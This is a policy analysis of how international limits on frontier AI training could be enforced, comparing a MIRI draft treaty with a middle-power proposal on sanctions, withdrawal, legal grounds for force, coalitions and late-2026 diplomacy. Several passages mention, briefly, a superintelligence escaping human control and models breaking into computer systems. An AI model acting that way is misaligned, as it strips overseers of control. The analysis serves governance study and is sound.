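The middle-power proposal is mainly a way to press states to accept rules like those in the MIRI draft. It would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would then restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them.

The penalties rise as a state or company outside the verification system pursues more dangerous research. They start with tighter export controls and move to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defense.

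| | MIRI draft | Middle-power proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Breach of limits on training, chips or research | Crossing red lines for AI research |
| Decision | United States and China by consensus, or any member acting alone | Response fixed in advance, imposed by all members together |
| Penalties | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force | Export controls, targeted sanctions, embargo, isolation, force in extreme cases |
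| Non-parties | No AI chips or chip-making machines | Trade restrictions from the start, rising with the danger |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice and removal of chips | A state outside the system faces the restrictions on non-members |
| Way back | Stop the work or give up the chips concerned | Join the verification system |

The middle-power ladder is more predictable, because it fixes the joint response to each red line in advance. But it leaves less room for error, because red lines for research are harder to check than a count of operations, and members could not easily soften an automatic embargo if the evidence turned out to be weak. The MIRI draft allows for such cases, but it also permits the vetoes described earlier.

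Complete isolation is also the last economic step, so members that imposed it would have no economic leverage left. The proposal concedes that isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is close, because that country might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests", a phrase from arms control treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. During those 12 months it must send its larger groups of chips and its chip-making machines abroad or make them permanently unusable. The remaining members may still use force against it after it leaves.

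*Article XV*, the website's earlier version, would have an international agency approve where the chips went. The November draft gives that power to the Executive Council. If China wanted to leave, the United States would be very unlikely to let it choose a friendly custodian, and China could veto any other custodian.

A government that leaves in order to build superintelligence has a strong reason to keep its chips. The 12 months would help the other members only if that government handed over its chips, or if its refusal gave them an early warning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

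Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. He imagines that a country outside the agreement has obtained enough chips to catch up with the leading members and is starting to build a data centre. The members need to be free to resume development before that country overtakes them. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build, while the quickest planned site of a gigawatt or more would take 12. Four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

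Finke's notice period is meant to reassure members that they will not be trapped in the agreement while an outsider overtakes them, whereas Scher and colleagues' is meant to stop a member from leaving with its chips. If members could reliably keep advanced chips from outsiders, there would be little reason to allow a quick exit. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

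States might still be able to withdraw lawfully if the treaty had no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. A state may also invoke a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, if the change removes an essential basis of the state's consent and radically changes its remaining obligations. Finke thinks an outsider about to overtake the members could be such a case. But if the treaty discussed this danger when members signed it, they would find it hard to argue that the change was unforeseen.

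### When to lift the limits

Penalties also depend on how long the rules are supposed to last. If a limit is due to expire in six months, a sanction that takes a year to hurt may deter very little. But a government that sees no end to the limit may conclude that it has to cheat to get the benefits of more powerful AI.

Finke examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that stated what achievement would end the treaty. He judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four standards, in order of importance: whether a condition tracks the real danger, leaves governments enough freedom, is easy to verify and has worked before.

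A fixed end date for the limit is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing a burst of training, so the risk would jump just as the limit ended. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence that more powerful models are safe, and someone who wanted the limit to continue could cause accidents deliberately. An expert council might track the danger better, but governments may not accept its judgement, since they might worry about different risks, such as unemployment or losing control of AI. If ending the limit required a joint international AI project, a country whose participation was required could keep the limit in place by refusing to join.

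Finke therefore recommends that the first phase last five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties cannot agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The MIRI draft has no end date and provides for a review conference every three years. Possible conditions for lifting its limits include a record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) over several years, expert agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Any change to the main text needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could keep the limits in force indefinitely. Finke's plan favours a government that wants to resume development, because that government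 can refuse both the conditions and the extension.

Finke envisages raising the computing limit in stages, which could also strengthen enforcement. If members moved from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP after several safe years, they could hold a recent violator at the old limit. That penalty would disrupt little of the members' trade, and the violator could have it lifted by complying.

### The legal basis of each step

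States can lawfully impose some penalties even if the target has done nothing wrong. No state has a general duty to admit another's officials, give it aid or buy from it, so visa bans and cuts in aid are usually lawful. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion.

A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as suspending an air transport treaty, that a state may take in response to another state's illegal act. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out rules for countermeasures that suit graduated sanctions well. The injured state must first ask the violator to comply, though it may act urgently to preserve its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and aimed at restoring compliance. They must end when the violator complies, and they may not involve force.

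Two legal limits on countermeasures weaken the AI proposals. A state that never joined an AI agreement has not broken it, so members cannot use countermeasures against it for training a large model. Lawyers also disagree about whether states not directly injured by a violation may take countermeasures on behalf of a wider group. An AI agreement could settle this among its members by declaring that every violation injures all of them.

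Chip bans may also conflict with trade law, which generally forbids members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) from restricting exports to one another. A security exception in the WTO's main treaty on goods allows a state to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in listed circumstances, which include supplying armed forces and an "emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides when the exception applies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia disagreed. It held that it could check whether an emergency existed, though it accepted Russia's claim that one did. In 2022, WTO panels rejected the United States' use of the exception to justify steel tariffs.

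AI chips are much more closely connected to security than steel is, but a government would find it harder to defend a wider ban on exports to a non-party, such as one covering ordinary phone processors, food or clothing. The practical risk from a WTO ruling is small for now. The WTO's appeal body has lacked enough judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing it.

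Action through the Security Council would have the strongest legal basis. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order every state to impose sanctions, and it can authorise force. The target need not have broken a treaty, so the Council could act against countries outside an AI agreement. In 2004 it required all states, including those that had not joined the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state groups. It could impose similar requirements for large training runs, but the United States or China could veto them.

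Both designs would justify using force without the Council's approval as self-defence, and lawyers would object most strongly to this justification. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments and lawyers accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from the *Caroline* affair, a dispute over a British raid on an American ship in 1837, and requires a need for self-defence that is instant and overwhelming and leaves no time for deliberation. A training run is not an attack, and the company behind it may have no hostile intent.

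The reply in both designs is that nobody could defend against a superintelligence once it existed, so a state would have to act earlier. Some lawyers accept that a state may act in self-defence when it has its last chance to prevent an attack, but even they usually require evidence that somebody is planning one. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it could operate, arguing that a later strike would have spread radioactive material. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq went on to build a larger secret programme.

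Members of an agreement cannot remove the difficulty by declaring certain research equivalent to an armed attack. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, and a declaration among members does not end a non-member's protection from force. Members could consent to force on their own territory, but lawyers would dispute whether consent given years earlier still counted if the government under attack objected. If most states endorsed such a rule, it might gradually influence general international law, though probably too slowly to cover the first use of force.

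### Force as the last step

MIRI presents its draft agreement as a way to avert war. MIRI argues that governments that understood the danger might attack a rival's AI projects even without an agreement, so an agreement should give them verification, a way to settle disputes, and milder penalties to try first.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made a related prediction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect great powers to use cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres to prevent a rival from developing superintelligence alone. Each power would then hold back because it expected the others to wreck its project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence, and describes it as both the likely outcome and one worth making more stable.

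Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and assigns each a probability. He takes the United States as the leader in AI and China as its rival:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. If so, China attacks American AI development severely enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
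3. If it does, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

Multiplying these three estimates gives about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 51 per cent if each estimate were 80 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if each were 50 per cent.

One problem with Delaney's second claim is that AI has no obvious red line. A nuclear strike is a single event, but a company can enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, without giving its rival a clear moment to act. Delaney notes that vague threats can still deter, and that an attacker could start with small acts of sabotage to show where its limit lies. A treaty would at least set the same limit for both sides, and inspectors could report who had crossed it. The two sides would still have to agree on how far a training run must exceed the limit to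 justify more than sanctions.

His third claim is the most dangerous one to get wrong. The United States might not believe the threat, might move its work to protected sites, or might retaliate to avoid looking weak, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Delaney concludes that whether this kind of deterrence is desirable depends on how one compares the harm of a nuclear war with the danger of an unrestrained race. He thinks a stable arrangement would need sound verification in any case, since each side would otherwise suspect a secret attempt and be tempted to move first.

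Fear alone could also start a war. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival might attack because it believed American AI threatened its survival, even if the technology could never give the United States that much power. They note that experts disagree widely on the odds, with Hendrycks and his co-authors near the high end. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions used to justify a race, above all that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also imply that racing could cause a great-power war.

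Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could lower this risk by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They point to two obstacles. A country that has become far more powerful may worry less about the consequences of breaking a promise, and a later government may have different intentions. But a rival that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible may need only modest reassurance.

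The MIRI draft's promise that protective actions will not aim at regime change faces the same obstacles. A government whose data centres had just been attacked could not know where the attack would stop, and Iraq's experience in the 1990s gives it reason to doubt the promise. The Iranian case also shows that a strike can end the inspections that would reveal whether the strike worked.

Force might be less tempting if a lead in AI were worth less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that it may be more feasible to steer AI towards forms that favour defenders than to restrict its capabilities. Steering AI this way would not stop a superintelligence that escaped human control, the main danger the MIRI draft addresses.

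### How fast a violation can happen

An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The table assumes that training runs at 40 per cent of this speed, slightly less than earlier sections assumed, and that the chips work together without delays. The first column of results is for the MIRI draft's limit on further training of existing models, the second is for its limit on training new models, and the third is for a run a hundred times larger.

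| H100s | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 495 years |
| 100 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest group that may go unregistered, would take two years rather than five to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, assuming 50 per cent utilisation and less precise, faster arithmetic. Either way, inspectors and courts have time to deal with the smallest violators.

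With 1,000 chips, inspecting a training run before it ends depends on early detection. Under the MIRI draft, a government can hold off inspectors for six days after a complaint by using all the time it is allowed, even if the Council acts at once. With that delay, a complaint on the first day of a 29-day run would bring inspectors in with 23 days of training left, but a complaint on day 24 would bring them in too late. With 10,000 chips, the run would be over before the accused government had to answer. A member can also ask the Council directly for an inspection, which could cut the wait to a day or less, but only if both powers agreed immediately.

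Economic penalties are far slower. The Security Council took more than four years to sanction Iran after the first public evidence of its secret nuclear sites, although it had imposed an embargo on Iraq within four days of the invasion of Kuwait. The European oil embargo, one of the strongest measures against Iran, had been in force for over a year before Iran accepted an interim deal. Economic sanctions therefore cannot stop a 29-day training run that has already started.

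The MIRI draft puts sanctions before force except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", but almost any large training run is time-sensitive. A government that wanted to strike could therefore nearly always claim the exception. To keep force as a last resort, members would need a peaceful step that works within hours.

Scher and colleagues mention some possible measures in their discussion of withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut down the chips. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running, so that members could stop a violator by withholding approval. Members could also keep important chips in third countries, which could confiscate them. The draft requires none of these measures, but it lists remote deactivation among the methods its technical body might adopt.

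A shutdown switch could itself become a powerful weapon, since a rival could trigger it in an unrelated dispute and a hacker might find a way to do the same. It would also have no effect on undeclared chips that were never fitted with one. Approvals that expire unless renewed seem safer, because a mistaken refusal can be reversed before a business has lost its hardware. Until such methods exist, the quickest peaceful response is for inspectors already on site to cut the power.

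### When a slow response still matters

A forbidden programme usually takes more than one run, because developers test ideas, repeat failed runs and train new versions. Suppose a state needs 20 runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, in sequence, to get the model it wants. With 1,000 chips, this would take about 19 months. If members took a full year to stop it, the state would complete 12 runs, but they would still prevent the last eight. With 10,000 chips, it would finish all 20 in under two months.

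A programme that grows also needs more chips. Suppose the state has 10,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The run would take nine and a half months, or 29 days if the state could buy another 90,000. Refusing to sell it the chips gives the other members more than eight extra months, even if the state's government never changes its mind. The state would also need somewhere to house the new chips. The record for building such a site is about four months, which would give satellites and informants time to find it before training starts.

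The project needs its specialists to stay until it ends. Visa bans make it harder to recruit them abroad, and the MIRI draft offers asylum to people who report violations and to their families. An unhappy engineer has little time to decide during a single three-day run, but over a programme of several years many people have repeated chances to leave or report it.

A model can also cross the threshold without being dangerous. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by mid-2025. They set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous, to leave a margin for better algorithms. A first violation slightly above the limit might therefore produce only capabilities that already exist, so members could start with more inspections and a temporary halt to chip deliveries.

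Nobody knows how wide the margin is between the draft's thresholds and the amount of computation at which AI becomes dangerous. If danger began at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP with the algorithms of 2025, and the computation needed fell by a factor of three each year, the margin would be gone in a little over four years, about as long as it took to impose the first sanctions on Iran. Violators can also save computation by starting from existing models whose weights are public. In an emergency, the draft lets the head of its technical body tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve the change.

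## Which coalition could enforce a global limit

A group of governments has to impose the penalties, often on states that never accepted the limit. The United States and China could lead that group together, the United States could lead its allies without China, or middle powers could act without either. The three coalitions differ in what they control, which states they would have to restrain, how those states could retaliate, and what might split the coalition.

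### The United States and China together

About 82 per cent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States or China. A coalition of the two and their close allies would also control every stage of chip production. MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any country outside that coalition to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

This coalition would have to restrain the states that stayed outside. A company could move forbidden research to an unmonitored country, and researchers could follow. MIRI points out that few people can advance frontier AI, so even a handful leaving would matter. The worst case is an outsider that thinks it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it. If members with their own chips doubted that they could stop the outsider, they might abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first.

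MIRI's main answer is to deny chips to countries outside the coalition and wait for their existing ones to fail or become obsolete, which could take a long time. Suppose one such country has 1 per cent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of them fail each year. After three years it would still have about 146,000, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about five hours. Chip denial therefore works against countries that have few chips to begin with, so the coalition has to include the countries that have many.

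Under MIRI's proposal, the coalition would encourage other countries to join by offering access to its computing clusters for approved uses. Richer members would help poorer ones with technology and the cost of monitoring, which is hardest for small economies to bear. Countries that still refused to join would face trade restrictions and visa bans. Members would also forbid their own citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise assisting banned research anywhere, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work.

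Most countries outside the coalition could do little to retaliate. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, which would make an attack on their data centres extremely dangerous, but both depend heavily on trade with China. Chinese trade weakened earlier sanctions on North Korea, Russia and Iran, so a coalition that included China would have economic leverage that those sanctions lacked.

The coalition has no comparable leverage over its two leaders, the United States and China. Either could respond to the other's cheating by restricting exports, with China withholding rare earths or the United States withholding chips. Each used such restrictions in 2025 to win concessions from the other. But a government that expected a decisive lead from cheating might accept those losses, and no third country could add much pressure without risking its own trade or protection. Either country's strongest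 threat is to resume its own development, which would end the agreement.

The United States and China might also find it easier to restrain others than themselves. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds that only one multilateral arrangement for powerful military technology has a strong precedent. It combines non-proliferation with rules on use, as the nuclear regime does. That regime lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons while almost all others forgo them. An AI version could stop new competitors but leave the American and Chinese programmes running. The paper adds that the IAEA's methods apply largely to regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to similarly invasive monitoring.

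A dispute between the leaders would split this coalition. It could start with an ambiguous inspection result or something unrelated to AI, such as a crisis over Taiwan.

### The United States and its allies without China

A coalition of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand would produce about 56 per cent of the world's output. With Taiwan, it would design and make nearly all the best AI chips and the machines needed to produce them. Its members already cooperate on export controls, so it would be the easiest of the three coalitions to assemble.

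The coalition's main target would be China, which already has about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including chips its companies rent abroad. A single training run using a tenth of them would reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the highest limit in any of the draft agreements, in about three and a half months. The coalition could slow the growth of China's computing power, but it could not enforce even that limit without China's consent.

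The coalition would also have to decide whether to limit itself. MIRI argues that a halt by the leading country alone would probably not be enough, because the second country would catch up and continue. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. If Chinese developers kept up their pace after an American halt, they would match the frozen American models in well under a year. If the coalition instead kept developing AI while denying chips to China, it would protect its lead without creating a global limit.

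Such a policy could also provoke the race it was meant to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid giving it a reason to. It recommends that the United States improve AI safety on its own and with others. It warns that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead. If the Chinese government could not measure the American lead, it might overestimate it.

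China could retaliate by withholding rare earths from the allies as well as the United States, or by putting military pressure on Taiwan. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is also courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. A country that has not chosen a side has less to lose when American companies refuse to serve it if it can download a capable Chinese model.

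The allies would bear much of the cost of this policy without controlling it. Dutch and Korean firms sell to China, and their governments have seen Washington repeatedly change its rules. Those governments might reasonably ask why their companies should give up sales that Washington allowed Nvidia to make. The coalition therefore looks more useful as a way to bring China into an agreement than as a substitute for an agreement.

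### Middle powers and the 20 per cent threshold

The middle-power proposal would start without the United States or China. Its drafters argue that without such an agreement, a middle power can only ally with one superpower and hope that the winner of the race respects its sovereignty. Vision of Humanity's *The Great Fragmentation* (2026) finds that many middle-sized states have become more influential and have decided not to align with either superpower. That may make them willing to act without the superpowers, but it could also make them reluctant to join a new bloc.

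The agreement would not take effect until its members accounted for 20 per cent of both world output and world population, so a government could sign early without immediately confronting a superpower or paying for sanctions too weak to work. Reaching the threshold would also show each signatory that enough others are serious.

There is no accepted list of middle powers, as the Carnegie Endowment notes, so many combinations of countries are possible. The table uses rounded 2025 figures, with output at market exchange rates.

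| Group | World output | World population | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5% | No |
| EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand | 30% | 9% | No |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa | 7% | 25% | No |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes |
| The EU and the six rich countries above, with India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| The EU and the six rich countries above, with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |

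The population rule prevents rich countries from starting alone. Former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen has proposed the Democracies-7, an alliance of democracies with around 30 per cent of world output (Rasmussen, 2026, *After the Rupture*). The second row shows that a group of that economic size can have less than half the required population. India is the most valuable recruit because India and the EU could meet both conditions on their own. Without India, the rich group would need at least four other populous countries.

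India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty let some states keep nuclear weapons but not others. An AI agreement with the same rules for everyone might suit India better, but India also wants a large AI industry of its own. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so negotiators would need a special form of membership for it, such as the "separate customs territory" status it used to join the World Trade Organization.

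Reaching the threshold would not give the coalition much economic power over the United States. American exports of goods and services are worth about 11 per cent of the country's output. If a coalition with 20 per cent of world output bought a proportional share of them, an embargo would stop sales worth about 3 per cent of American output. The actual loss would be smaller, because American firms could sell some of the goods elsewhere. When past sanctions succeeded, the target lost 3.3 per cent of its income on average, and the demands were usually much less ambitious than giving up frontier AI.

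The coalition would also suffer more than its target. If trade between them were balanced, the same embargo would cost the members sales worth nearly 4 per cent of their combined output, which is smaller than the target's. China would be somewhat more vulnerable than the United States, since its exports are worth about 20 per cent of its output and, by the same method, it would lose sales worth about 5 per cent of its output.

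The drafters expect the coalition to grow, since each new member makes staying outside more expensive. They hope that one superpower will eventually join, either to avoid isolation or to weaken the other. If China joined, the coalition could in principle include up to 74 per cent of the world economy, enough to pass the tipping point in the earlier trade example. But Japan and Taiwan would find it hard to join China in an embargo against the United States, their main protector.

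### The countries that make the chips

The coalition would have more influence through chip production than through general trade. The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling and servicing its chipmaking machines. Japanese firms supply around half of the world's silicon wafers and most of the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers put on them. South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, and Taiwan could withhold the chips themselves. If any one of these countries withheld its exports, it would seriously disrupt the supply of new AI chips.

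A cut-off of new chips would not affect those already in use. The United States has roughly 14 million H100-equivalents, and a tenth of them could perform 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in about three weeks. The cut-off would mainly prevent growth. If American computing power would otherwise have grown by the recent global factor of 3.3 a year, then after a year without new chips the United States would have less than a third of the computing power it had expected. This would slow a programme that needed ever larger training runs.

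The four chip-making economies also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light source for its most advanced machines in California, and TSMC uses American machines and chip-design software. The United States could cut off both companies with the same rules it already applies to China. But that would also stop production of chips the United States wants, which weakens the threat. It could still get some chips at home, since TSMC has plants in Arizona and Micron is an American memory maker.

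The United States could make a stronger threat, which is to withdraw military protection. It has about 50,000 troops in Japan and 28,500 in South Korea, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States, but it depends on American weapons and on the possibility that American forces would help it against China. A Taiwanese government would therefore be very unlikely to ban chip exports to the United States unless it believed that an American superintelligence was more dangerous than a Chinese invasion.

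The United States may also keep fewer of its chips in other countries. In November 2026 President Trump said that American companies would not be allowed to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If the government enforced such a ban, middle powers would have fewer American-owned chips on their territory to inspect or switch off in a dispute.

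### Retaliation and defection

Critics of the middle-power proposal argue that a superpower would accept very large costs for a decisive lead. If sanctions cost the United States 3 per cent of a year's output annually for three years, the total would be 9 per cent of a year's output. A president who saw even a one-in-ten chance of a lead worth a full year's output would value that chance at 10 per cent, and so would continue development. Leaders who expected superintelligence within a few years would be the hardest to deter, because they would expect the sanctions to end soon.

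The drafters accept much of this and reply that the coalition should form before the superpowers become confident of success. After that point, they argue, economic pressure might at least slow the American and Chinese programmes while middle powers prepared to deter them militarily. It is hard to believe that most members could do so. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but threatening to use them over a training run would invite their own destruction. Sabotage is more plausible, though it could still start a war.

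Another reply is that racing may not serve the superpowers' own interests. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for a decisive lead would raise the risks of great-power war, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy. A president who believed this would see less to gain from winning than the calculation above implies. But this reply depends on persuading superpower governments, whereas the proposal was designed to work without their initial cooperation.

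Critics also expect the United States to press members to leave one at a time. It might threaten a country with tariffs and offer to exempt it if it left. Recent American policy makes such threats believable. The Toda Peace Institute (2026) points to Trump's coercive use of tariffs, his threats to absorb Canada and his demand that Denmark hand over Greenland. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, responded by urging middle powers to cooperate for their own protection.

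The coalition could compensate a member that came under economic pressure. For example, if tariffs cost a member with 2 per cent of world output 5 per cent of its income, and the other members together had 18 per cent of world output, they could cover the whole loss with about 0.6 per cent of their income. This works when one country is targeted at a time, but if the United States put similar tariffs on every member, there would be no unharmed members to pay the compensation.

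The drafters have also suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. These would make leaving less attractive, but they would also discourage governments from joining, especially any that feared they might one day have to choose between the coalition and American protection.

Europe has a further weakness, because EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states, so any one of them can block sanctions. If each government had a 3 per cent chance of giving way to outside pressure, independently of the others, the chance of at least one giving way would be 56 per cent. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, sees a deeper division between Europeans who want to stay close to the United States and those who want more independence. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that the EU should give up its unanimity requirement and form a real defence union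 if it wants to lead the middle powers.

The proposal relies mainly on shared fear to prevent defection. If leaders believe that a superpower with superintelligence would at best dismantle their state and at worst lose control and cause human extinction, trade concessions will not tempt them to leave the coalition. This belief would hold the coalition together better than any penalty, but few governments have shown that they hold it. Canada or Denmark might instead join because it resented American pressure, but it could then leave if the United States offered to end that pressure.

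### Whether major powers have given up such a technology before

All three coalitions require at least one major power to stop developing a technology that it might consider decisive. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, major powers have never clearly held back a powerful military technology unless they had a ready substitute for it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty fits this claim because it banned only land-based missiles, so the United States and the Soviet Union could keep missiles of similar range on ships and aircraft.

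Biological weapons are another example of how having a substitute may make it easier for a government to give up a weapon. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons, while germs were slow and unpredictable and might infect its own side. But a substitute does not guarantee compliance with a treaty that nobody can verify. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it signed the convention and secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme.

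Missile defence is a harder test because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had another way to stop a missile in flight, so in a narrow sense the technology had no substitute. The ABM Treaty still limited it for 30 years. The treaty originally let each country defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors per site, and from 1974 only one site. It also banned developing and testing systems based at sea, in the air or in space.

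However, each country could discourage an attack by threatening to retaliate with its own missiles, which were cheaper and more reliable than interceptors. The defences of the time also worked poorly, and the United States closed its only site in 1976 after a few months of full operation. It left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted defences against countries with small arsenals. If retaliation counts as a substitute for defence, the case supports the claim. But a counterexample is hard to imagine with a definition that broad, since a major power nearly always has some other means of protecting itself.

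For AI, the nearest substitute might be the specialised systems and existing models that the MIRI draft would still permit. Generals who thought these were enough for intelligence analysis or air defence would have less reason to insist on superintelligence. But they would not accept them as a substitute if they expected superintelligence to defeat every other weapon. Limits on earlier weapons also give no precedent for a technology its makers might be unable to control, and that danger could make governments more willing to stop developing it.

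Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider an international monopoly, in which a single organisation controls the most advanced AI. Some policymakers preferred this approach for nuclear energy in the 1940s. An AI monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than limits on every country's programme, and would give each member a share in the leading system instead of a national lead, but governments would have to give up more sovereignty. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a non-proliferation regime or verified limits would be most feasible.

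### Diplomacy in late 2026

The United States and China discussed AI risks in 2026 but did not agree to limit AI development. After Xi Jinping visited the White House in September, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the term does not mean that the dialogue is about preventing systems far more capable than humans.

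Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify an alert and what the two governments would have to tell each other. One possible trigger is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. The China specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on. Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship allowed.

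Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set slightly higher expectations for November, saying in a speech that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, there was still no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

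Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account said that AI should remain under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* from Centrum.cz. In 2024 President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding would cover more operations, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

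Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. He gave no details of their content, date or enforcement. VOA reported that he had said during the same trip that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. His government had tightened limits on Chinese access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi were expected to hold another summit in December, at the G20 meeting in Miami.

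Some of the companies that Trump does not want to restrain have asked for a slower pace. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a global slowdown in developing advanced models, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Trump dismissed claims that AI could take over the world and said that the United States could not let China take the lead. Competitors could likewise overtake a company that slowed down alone.

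Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a pledge with the White House in late September to strengthen their internal oversight. On 3 December they added deadlines. They were to hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, both by the end of that month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

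| Announcement | What an outsider could check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Whether meetings take place | A threshold for alerts and a duty to report |
| Human control of major military decisions | Nothing yet | A written text, definitions and monitoring |
| US–China "joint guardrails" | Nothing yet | All details |
| Calls by AI company leaders for a slower pace | Nothing | A promise to stop or slow any project |
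| American companies' oversight pledge | Whether they hire an auditor and meet the dates | Limits on training, and any role for other countries |

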